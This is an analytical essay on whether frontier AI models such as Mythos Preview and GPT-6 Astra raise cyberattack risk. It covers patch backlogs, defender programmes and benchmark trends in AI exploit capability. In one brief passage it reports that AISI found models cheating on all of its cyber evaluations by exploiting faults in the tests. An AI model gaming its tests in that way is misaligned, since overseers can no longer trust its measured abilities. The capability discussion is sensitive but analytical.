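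These people have commercial interests too. Semgrep sells tools for finding flaws in code, so a model that does this better competes with it. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, have less to gain. Swire said that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors saw Mythos as "pretty much more of the same", according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* (2026). Martin called it "a big deal" but compared its success in AISI's first tests, where the defences were close to non-existent, to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. That objection was good in April, but it is weaker now that AISI has built a harder network and both Astra models have got through it.

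Bruce Schneier is only partly a sceptic, though he is often listed as one. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he dismissed the launch as "very much a PR play" but wrote that the people panicking were right about the problem, if not about the date. Two weeks later, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he and Barath Raghavan called the model "a real but incremental step". They warned that people overlook large changes that arrive in small steps, because they compare each model with the last one and forget what was possible five years ago. For example, a rise of 26% a year might not alarm anyone in a given year, but it compounds to a tenfold rise in ten years.

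### New methods and greater scale

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the NCSC in January 2024, gives the most careful official version of the continuity view. The NCSC judged that the threat up to 2025 would come from "evolution and enhancement" of existing techniques. It expected AI to help most with deceiving people, especially for novices, who start from a low base. It expected minimal help for skilled attackers, and none for novices, in moving through a network after the first break-in. It also assumed no major AI breakthrough in that period, and warned that one could matter a great deal for zero-days.

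In May 2025 NCSC analysts extended the same judgement to 2027, and thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by then. In British intelligence assessments "unlikely" means roughly a 25% to 35% chance, so the analysts were not ruling them out. They added that technical surprise was likely. AISI's December test was not a real attack, so it does not refute the forecast, but it does make the forecast look less likely to hold.

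On 3 November 2026 the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The second remark predicts a very large increase, though sceptics like to quote the first. At the time, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found, but three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

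Data on actual misuse fit Horne's distinction fairly well. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted existing categories in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. TechTarget reports that under 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in Verizon's joint analysis with Anthropic involved uncommon techniques. The analysts cautioned that this "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published".

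A perfect fit with the catalogue is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the categories are broad and describe what an attacker does, whether a person or a machine does it. The most dangerous operation that Guru and colleagues examined, the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that they rated as medium risk. It differed from those accounts in that an AI agent linked the stages together and decided for itself what to do next, which a catalogue of techniques cannot show.

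The distinction matters to defenders because a really new method would get past precautions that work today. A company that has fixed a flaw is safe from attacks through that flaw, whether ten people or ten thousand machines try it. Horne's statement therefore implies that existing defences are still the right ones to use, but it leaves open how many attacks will reach organisations that lack them.

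### Tenfold growth with old methods

Losses can rise tenfold without any new methods if attackers use today's methods ten times as often. Something close to this has happened before, at least in the number of attacks. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University used to publish how many security incidents organisations reported to it each year. The table shows its counts beside estimates of the number of computers on the internet from the Internet Systems Consortium's January surveys.

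| Year | Incidents reported | Computers on the internet | Incidents per million computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 9,859 | 43 million | 228 |
| 2001 | 52,658 | 110 million | 481 |
| 2003 | 137,529 | 172 million | 801 |

Reported incidents rose 14-fold in four years. The centre that collected the reports then stopped publishing the count, saying that automated tools had made attacks so common that the number no longer meant much. Attackers in those years mostly exploited familiar kinds of flaw, and self-spreading programs had existed since the 1980s. So the fact that attackers are using familiar methods is not evidence that a rise in attacks will be small.

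Sceptics can reply that these were incidents rather than losses. A single report might concern a brief probe of one website or a worm that infected thousands of machines, and nobody knows whether the average incident did more or less harm in 2003 than in 1999. Defences also caught up. In August 2004 Microsoft issued an update to Windows XP that turned on its firewall by default, and in the following years worms like those of 2001 and 2003 became rarer. Exploit kits declined for a similar reason, and in both cases a few large software companies protected millions of people who did nothing themselves.

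That reply depends on defenders having time. Microsoft's update came three years after the big worms of 2001, while the Five Eyes agencies now talk of months. It also depends on someone being able to change the software centrally, which is possible for browsers and phones but not for much industrial equipment. Schneier and Raghavan expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, after perhaps "a few years of constant hacks". The backlog of known flaws gives old methods plenty of room to spread, which is a problem here for the sceptics who cite that backlog as a reason to doubt the value of new flaws.

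A better reply is that the models may cause only part of any rise. Incidents rose 14-fold between 1999 and 2003, but the internet grew fourfold, so incidents per computer rose only 3.5 times. Better tools can explain at most that 3.5-fold rise, unless they also helped the internet grow. The same caution applies now. Breaches through software flaws were already becoming a larger share of the total before Mythos Preview, and ransoms grew fivefold in four years with hardly any help from AI. If losses rise tenfold by 2030 but would have risen threefold with the tools of 2025, frontier models would have raised the risk about 3.3 times.

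## The view that attackers gain first and defenders later

Some people expect the risk to rise for a time and then fall, perhaps to below where it began, while those who expect a new kind of threat or more of the same usually argue about a single increase. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker, and the flaw is useless to attackers once the maker has fixed it and everyone has installed the fix. But this takes defenders time, and an attacker can start as soon as the model finds one flaw.

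Anthropic holds this view about its own models. Its May progress report on Project Glasswing said that the current period, when flaws are found quickly but patched slowly, "presents new risks". The company foresees a later world in which "hacking is far less prevalent". It did not say when that would come or estimate how much the risk would rise before then or fall afterward.

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says AI could benefit defenders overall if certain conditions are met. In April he told the agency's annual conference that AI offered "an opportunity for it to be a net positive for cyber defence", according to ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* (2026), and added that "we must embrace it, secure it and shape it" to achieve that. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* summarises an article in which Horne named the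 main condition, that suppliers use AI to find and fix weaknesses throughout the life of their products.

David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, is gloomier than Horne about the near future. In September he wrote that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". Martin later summarised this as an advantage for attackers "at least in the short term".

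*AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the historical case. Tuncdogan argues that new hacking tools do most of their damage before defenders adopt them. Metasploit and similar programs became standard for both attackers and defenders, who then competed on whatever the tools could not do. This is a weaker prediction than Anthropic's, because losses could stay about where they are now if both sides are better equipped but evenly matched.

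### The advantages on each side

Software makers have the source code, the human-readable text of a program. Attackers often have only the finished product, though anyone can read the code of open-source software. Makers can also scan new code and remove flaws before release, so attackers never get to use those flaws. Some makers also get strong models before the public does.

Fixes can make exploits that attackers have already paid for useless. Research by the think tank RAND, cited in RUSI's commentary, found that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after someone privately discovered the flaw. A zero-day exploit for a web browser can cost between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars. A state that has saved up such exploits loses them if software makers find the same flaws in their own scans and fix them.

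This view depends on different searchers finding the same flaws, and there is a little evidence that they do. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found, and by November it had marked more than 1,650 of the 7,349 entries as duplicates, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security firm VulnCheck. Patrick Garrity, who tracks the ledger for VulnCheck, thinks other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's findings wait in a queue. Some duplicates may instead be flaws that Anthropic recorded twice. If Garrity is right, the overlap helps defenders in the long run but is worrying for now, because attackers may be among those other people.

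Attackers need only one opening, and they know when they have found it. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Chismon cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so a model can keep trying by itself until one does. A defender who changes a live network gets no clear signal like that. Martin reports that a bad patch can cut off remote staff and a new firewall rule can break part of the business, so a person has to weigh each change and answer for it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

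Chismon's argument is strongest for running networks and much weaker for source code, because developers can check on a test machine that a fix stops the exploit without breaking the program. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses of AI for defenders: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response to them. Chismon's objection applies mostly to automated response, while Anthropic's optimism is mostly about hardening, so both could be right.

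### What Glasswing and Daybreak provide

Project Glasswing began in April with about a dozen large technology companies, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Members use Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws and share up to $100 million in usage credits. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

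People outside the programme get less powerful tools. Anthropic's business customers can use Claude Security, which scans code and proposes fixes with a publicly available model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that on 8 October Anthropic also launched a scanner that open-source maintainers can request for their own projects.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme combines the company's models with a code-scanning tool called Codex Security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* describes the two tiers that Daybreak has had for vetted defenders since August. Daybreak Blue gives them GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for advanced research and checking exploits. OpenAI created these tiers after many defenders complained that frontier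 models refused their requests.

The Blue tier may not do much about that complaint. In tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, the Blue version to 2% and the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.5%. A defender with Blue access therefore gets hardly more help than a member of the public in showing that a flaw is dangerous. This matters less to a team that only wants to fix the flaw.

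Daybreak also reaches organisations that would never apply for access themselves. OpenAI said in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that it was bringing the models to the security firms that other organisations already rely on. Axios names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that can build the models into their products and services. A separate scheme, Patch the Planet, helps open-source projects turn findings into fixes. More than 30 projects had joined by the summer, including cURL, Go and Python, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

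### What partners found and how much they fixed

Anthropic wrote that several of Glasswing's partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. It thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

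Epoch AI adds that Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made the more modest claim that Mythos Preview had helped it "identify additional opportunities" to strengthen code it had already tested heavily. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers but said the model had found no new kinds of flaw.

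These companies had free or subsidised access and searched much harder than usual, so the increase is not all due to the model. They are also among the best-staffed software makers in the world. Their results are good evidence that a rich company can fix its own code quickly.

Open-source software depends on maintainers, often volunteers, who have to check each reported flaw and write the fix. Anthropic's counts for these projects cover flaws of every severity. The May figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance, and Anthropic (2026) published the November figures on its dashboard.

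| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Between those dates Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23.

In May, Anthropic partly attributed the low number of patches to the software industry's convention of giving maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and it expected many more patches soon. By the end of August, that limit had passed for all the flaws reported by 22 May. Even if every patch counted by November had gone to those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. Anthropic's count misses some patches that maintainers issue without an announcement, but Anthropic also admitted that it was adding to "an already-overloaded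 security ecosystem". Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

The backlog is probably smaller than 4,458, because many of the reports are wrong. Poireault notes that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, received 45 and had assessed most by early November. He rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. If half of all 5,087 reports were false alarms, maintainers would have fixed about a quarter of the real flaws.

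Garrity's count for VulnCheck looks much worse, with only 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, but most of those findings are candidates that Anthropic has not yet reported to anyone. Garrity also concluded that fixes had almost stopped, because the ledger gained only 15 between September and November. But the count on Anthropic's separate dashboard rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from the September figure of 421 given in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so the ledger seems to be badly out of date. That supports Schneier's complaint in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders have to take too much on trust.

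People fix vulnerabilities much faster in code they own. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Security in its first three weeks. OpenAI reported in June that Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March and that human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. It also reported that software had automatically judged more than 500,000 findings to be fixed. The second count is weak evidence, since a finding can disappear when someone rewrites the code for another reason, and nobody has published how many of the findings were dangerous.

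### Patching against the clock

When a software maker issues a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it fixes. Every patch therefore starts a race between attackers and the people who have to install it. A wave of patches can raise the risk for a while, even though each one makes the software safer.

The NCSC expects such a wave, and its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, urges organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. Computer Weekly reported that he also predicted a "forced correction" of weaknesses that the industry had left in its software for years. By November the updates were large. *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, a bulletin from CESNET, the operator of the Czech academic network, lists 204 fixes in Google's Chrome browser and 318 in Atlassian's workplace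 software.

How fixes reach users matters more than how many there are. Chrome normally updates itself, so its users got all 204 fixes by restarting the browser. Companies that run Atlassian's software on their own servers have to schedule the update, test it and accept some downtime.

Owners can return to their earlier level of exposure even if they patch more slowly than attackers build exploits. In the figures given earlier, attackers took an average of 23 days to use a newly disclosed flaw in 2025, and the median organisation took 43 days to fully fix known exploited flaws, a gap of about 20 days of exposure per flaw. If attackers had an exploit after 20 hours, an owner would have to patch within about 21 days to keep that gap the same. The 23-day and 43-day figures come from different datasets, so this is only a rough guide.

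If attackers exploited more flaws, an owner would have to patch faster to keep the total days of exposure across all flaws at the 2025 level. The next table shows how quickly the owner would have to patch.

| Number of exploited flaws compared with 2025 | Patching time needed |
|---|---|
| The same | 21 days |
| Twice as many | 11 days |
| Five times as many | 5 days |
| Ten times as many | 3 days |

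A well-run company can realistically aim to halve its patching time, but patching everything in three days is unrealistic for most organisations unless the software updates itself. In December the NCSC advised patching within hours and putting fewer systems on the internet, according to KBY Technologies.

Recent figures give little sign that owners are catching up. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the credit-rating company Moody's that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Moody's and Verizon may measure patching times differently, so this doesn't show that patching has become slower.

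### Why it matters how long the rise lasts

Suppose cyberattacks cost a country $10 billion a year. If losses rise tenfold for two years and then fall to half their original level, they total $240 billion over ten years, compared with $100 billion if nothing changes and $1 trillion if the tenfold rise lasts. The temporary rise is much less harmful than the lasting one, but it still more than doubles the total losses.

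The later savings can take a long time to make up for the early losses. Two years at ten times the normal level add $180 billion in losses. If the country then saved $5 billion a year, it would need 36 years to break even. If losses had only doubled in those two years, it would need four years. So even if defenders win in the end, the transition may not be worth its cost. Firms that go bankrupt in the first year also get no benefit from the safer years.

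Delaying attackers' access to a new capability helps more if the rise in losses is temporary. Each month of delay lets defenders use the capability to fix flaws before attackers get it, which lowers the peak. This is the reasoning behind Glasswing. If the rise is permanent, a delay mostly postpones the losses, so governments would do better to focus on lasting changes, such as replacing old equipment or making suppliers liable for insecure products. Insurers could cover a two-year peak from reserves, but would have to raise premiums or stop offering cover if losses stayed high.

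A temporary rise in risk and a lasting one look the same in their first year, but one useful sign is whether defenders are running out of flaws to find. Evidence from cURL is encouraging. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners before Glasswing, and Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview then found only one low-severity vulnerability. None of the many later reports had led to a confirmed serious flaw by early November.

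The evidence from Firefox points the other way. According to RUSI's commentary, an earlier Claude model had found 22 security flaws in the browser, and Mythos Preview then helped to find 271. If each new generation of models finds many flaws that the last one missed, defenders will face a series of transitions. But Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, in which case less of the increase would be due to the model. cURL is far smaller than a browser, so it is easier to clean up and a poor guide to how long large programs will take.

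### Small organisations and equipment that nobody can update

A dental practice or a parish council does not write software and will never join Glasswing, but it benefits when its suppliers find flaws and send out fixes that install themselves. A small firm that keeps its email and files with a large cloud provider could become safer without doing anything, while one that runs its own old server gains nothing until someone updates it. ADS reports that the British government advises small firms to use the NCSC's free toolkit, get the Cyber Essentials certificate and sign up for warnings of possible attacks. This advice is sensible, but someone at the firm has to find time to follow it.

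Chismon's objection about responsibility is more serious here too. A large company can pay someone to decide whether an urgent patch is safe to install. A firm with ten employees usually has to choose between updating automatically, which carries a small risk of disruption, and patching late. Automatic updates seem clearly better for most such firms, even after the CrowdStrike failure.

Total losses could stay high even after the best defenders have gained the advantage, because other organisations may remain exposed. Suppose that half of all losses now fall on organisations whose software updates itself and half on those that patch late or never. If losses in the first group fall by 80% and those in the second triple, the total rises by 60%. The total falls only if the second group's losses stay below 1.8 times their current level. They might well exceed that, since criminals who can no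 longer break into well-protected firms have a reason to target the others.

The optimistic argument is weakest for equipment that nobody can update. The makers of some industrial controllers and medical devices have closed or stopped issuing fixes, and other devices run processes that the owner can't interrupt for an update. When a model finds a flaw in one of these devices, the owner can't fix it, and publishing the flaw may help attackers more than defenders.

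Owners can still protect such equipment in other ways. New Zealand's NCSC's *Frontier AI* (2026) tells network defenders that effective security controls remain their best defence as people discover more flaws. The guidance in Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* is to reduce the number of old and industrial systems exposed to the internet, and to plan as if an intruder has already got in. These measures work even against flaws that nobody has found yet. They also cost money, and an operator that disconnects a remote pumping station may have to send an engineer there to make adjustments.

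Permanent improvement comes when owners replace the equipment, which happens slowly. If owners replace a twentieth of today's controllers each year, three-quarters of them will still be in service in five years. The dangerous period could last well over a decade for these owners, even if browsers and cloud services become much safer within two years.

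## Did offensive skill jump, or stay on its trend?

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that AI models are getting better at cyberattacks, but they disagree about whether Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the existing trend. Public tests suggest that it was about half a year ahead at building exploits, and that later models have not fallen back to the old trend. The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is much weaker, because software makers began searching harder at the same time.

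### Seven months ahead

For its June review, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index. Most measure how well a model builds exploits, and only one is about defence. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated each benchmark's difficulty and each model's skill by finding the values that best fit the published scores.

The best models' index scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. In April, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, which would otherwise have reached its score around November. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

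"Seven months ahead" measures time, not how much more skilled the model is or how many more attacks it adds. The size of the jump can be roughly estimated using AISI's finding, explained below, that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, seven months of progress multiplies the length by 2.8, and the interval of 3 to 13 months gives a range of 1.6 to 6.8, which is below tenfold. The conversion is loose because AISI and Epoch AI measure different things.

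The figure also doesn't show whether the lead would last. If later models returned to the earlier trend, Mythos Preview only brought forward by seven months a level of skill that was coming anyway, but if they stayed above it, later gains would also come earlier than the trend predicted.

How far ahead Mythos Preview appears also depends on where the trend line starts. Epoch AI found that the best models gained 14 points a year after September 2024 on its general index of AI capability, which covers far more than cyber, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. The speed-up came with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The cyber trend starts after that speed-up. A line drawn from 2022 would probably show Mythos Preview further ahead of the trend, along with most 2025 models.

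### Why GPT-5.5 looked just as good

Sceptics who found GPT-5.5 as good as Mythos Preview relied on AISI's first tests, which used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and the early Mythos Preview had 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The stronger version later finished AISI's simulated company network in six out of ten attempts, while the early version and GPT-5.5 each finished it in three. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck, but the stronger version also finished a second network that no model had finished before.

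The other source of confusion was that many tests were nearly saturated, meaning the best models were close to the highest possible score. In CyberGym, for example, models get descriptions of 1,507 old software flaws and must use each flaw to crash the affected program. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to work from, so a perfect model would score around 95%. Two models near that ceiling would get similar scores even if one were much more capable.

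New and harder tests then separated the models. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from the new ExploitBench and ExploitGym tests, AISI's simulated networks, and Anthropic's own test on cryptocurrency programs. The seven-month figure therefore depends heavily on a few tests, which is one reason to take the wide interval seriously.

### Tasks that take an expert hours

AISI estimates how long each task in its test suite would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

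Task length grows tenfold in about 27 months if it doubles every eight months, and in about 16 months if it doubles every 4.7. Staying on trend is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a sceptic who shows that a model is exactly on the faster trend has still accepted tenfold growth in task length every 16 months.

Other groups get similar rates. Lyptus Research, which tested models against ten professional security experts, found that offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general, using results from METR, a research non-profit.

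Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trend lines. AISI called their gains "some of the largest jumps" since its testing began, but left open whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Its test suite could not have settled this, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI therefore could not tell how much longer a task the model could handle. Experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates.

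The trend also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) AISI lets a model use. These results come with a cap of 2.5 million per task, which an attacker with money would have no reason to stick to. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a cap of 50 million, the longest task the best models can reliably complete goes from about 2 hours to about 14, and the trend over the past year becomes about 60% steeper. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so tests with a low cap hide part of their improvement.

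Cheating biases the results in the other direction. In July AISI announced it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that passes by exploiting a fault in the test has shown some ability, but not necessarily the skill the task was meant to measure.

### After April

Epoch AI's June index predates both Astra models, so other tests are needed to tell whether the lead lasted. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is the simplest to follow over time. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and scores its progress on each flaw across 16 levels. The lower levels cover reaching the faulty code and setting off the flaw, and the top level is running any code the attacker likes. AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.9 levels, or 62%, in May. OpenAI's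 September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Astra.

So a benchmark that still separated the best models in June was saturated by September. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on the general problem: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

OpenAI also worried about the perfect score because Astra might have seen these old flaws during training. It therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. A model gets credit on this version only for running its own code, which Astra did 39% of the time. Astra's memory of the old flaws may explain some of the drop from 100%. But the new version also requires attacks on official releases of Chrome, and some of its flaws may not allow full control, which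 would make a perfect score impossible.

FrontierCyber is probably the best public test of skill against real software. Irregular, a company that tests models with their developers, gives the model an ordinary product and a goal, with no planted flaw and no set path. Astra met the goal in 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top tier, "Elite". Irregular sets the tiers by predicted difficulty, and the predictions are not very good, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges (17%) than on the easy ones (14%). Still, Astra's failure to solve any Elite challenges fits Irregular's conclusion that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts reached a different conclusion,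 reporting working exploits for a hardened browser and operating system.

Here are the same two models on six tests. The figures come from OpenAI and Irregular.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's score as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading detection (Irregular) | 51% | 52% | 1.0 |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 1.3 |
| ExploitGym (898 known flaws) | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.4 |
| CyScenarioBench (attacks with many stages) | 27% | 59% | 2.2 |
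| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% | 2.5 |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% | 7.1 |

The last row overstates Astra's gain. OpenAI says in a footnote that a limit on the number of turns held GPT-5.6 Sol back, and that it scored 11.5% with fewer limits, which lowers the multiple to 3.4. Even with that correction, the rows differ enough that someone could cite one to call Astra a minor update or another to call it a revolution. The multiple depends on how hard the test is, because a few extra successes produce a huge ratio when the older model got almost nothing right.

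CyScenarioBench can be used to check whether April's lead lasted, because Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers are comparable. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, and Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June. On the old trend, models would have matched Mythos Preview around November, but by September Astra had twice Mythos Preview's success rate. That looks more like the whole trend shifting earlier than one model arriving early. However, if Mythos Preview was really only three months ahead, the old trend would have caught up with it by July.

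### Finding flaws

There is no comparable index for finding flaws, so people use counts of published vulnerabilities, most of which get an entry, known as a CVE, in a public catalogue. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity entries from 21 large software makers and open-source projects. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. In a later update, Epoch AI counted around 1,550 entries in June and 2,500 in July, compared with roughly 490 in the highest month before Mythos Preview.

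The rise extended beyond those 21. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset updated to 5 December, covers everyone who files entries. High and critical entries averaged about 1,630 a month in 2025 and reached 8,492 in October 2026, a little over five times as many. November had slightly fewer. Entries are dated by publication, and some of these flaws were found months earlier, including by Mythos Preview before its announcement.

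The fivefold rise in published flaws doesn't mean the ability to find them rose fivefold, because Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak also brought more money for searching. If companies put four times as much effort into searching and found five times as many flaws, each unit of effort yielded only 25% more. The true gain in ability could well be higher than 25%, because people usually find the easy flaws first and extra effort then yields less and less. But nobody has published how much the 21 organisations spent, so we can't tell from the counts how much of the rise came from greater skill and how much from more searching.

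Epoch AI describes a private Anthropic test that comes closest to a fair comparison. Models have to find a flaw in a program and use it to at least crash the program. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time, and Opus 4.8, a cheaper Claude model, succeeded 61.5% of the time. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the gap on the exploit tests.

AISLE, a start-up that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, argues that much of this ability was already available in inexpensive models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight spotted the best-known flaw, a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system. On a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, their answers ranged from an almost complete analysis to saying the code was sound.

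This is good evidence that small models can recognise a flaw when someone shows them where to look, but finding the right place is a large part of the job. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models were given the right code along with context and hints. This help matters, as AISLE's own follow-up shows. Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs the model reported a flaw that was no longer there.

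If ten of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed, a model that catches all ten but also wrongly flags two-thirds of the sound functions produces 6,670 reports, and somebody has to find the ten real ones among them. Fort agrees that AISLE's small experiments did not test finding flaws from scratch, and argues that the surrounding system matters more than the model. Replying to the same essay, Fort said that critics were confusing the experiments with AISLE's actual product. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports three more flaws that the product found in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its scan. AISLE has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the FreeBSD project confirmed the flaws, so they at least show that Mythos Preview had not found everything.

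Sceptics also often cite cURL. Mythos Preview's scan produced five findings, of which one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms about behaviour that cURL's documentation already explained, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing" and noted that every earlier AI tool had led to more fixes.

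Stenberg also cautions that the comparison is uneven, because the earlier tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. By May cURL was itself something like a saturated test. Several AI tools had already searched its code, so an excellent tool and a merely good one would both find very little. The result is still evidence that the earlier tools were good, which is how Epoch AI reads it. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's real advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, partly because it can try to build an exploit and see whether it works. That would save people a lot of checking, even if the model found hardly anything new.

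### How a smooth gain becomes a leap

The people who saw a leap and the people who saw steady progress could both be right about the same model. AISI's first simulated company network takes 32 steps to conquer. Suppose that a model has the same chance of success at each step, that one failure ends the attack, and that the steps are independent, so that succeeding at one doesn't change the odds at the next. The chance of finishing is the chance per step multiplied by itself 32 times:

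0.90³² ≈ 0.03

0.98³² ≈ 0.52

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% therefore raises the chance of completing the full attack from about 3% to about 52%. A modest gain on single steps can thus produce about fifteen times as many finished attacks.

The next table illustrates very smooth progress by starting with a weaker model and repeatedly halving its failure rate.

| Failure rate per step | Attacks completed | Multiple of the row above |
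|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08% | |
| 10% | 3.4% | 43 |
| 5% | 19% | 5.6 |
| 2.5% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 1.25% | 67% | 1.5 |

For a long time the model seems useless at complete attacks, but then it finishes a good share of them within two or three halvings. After that, each halving multiplies the share by less, so a tenfold gain of this kind can't happen twice on the same target.

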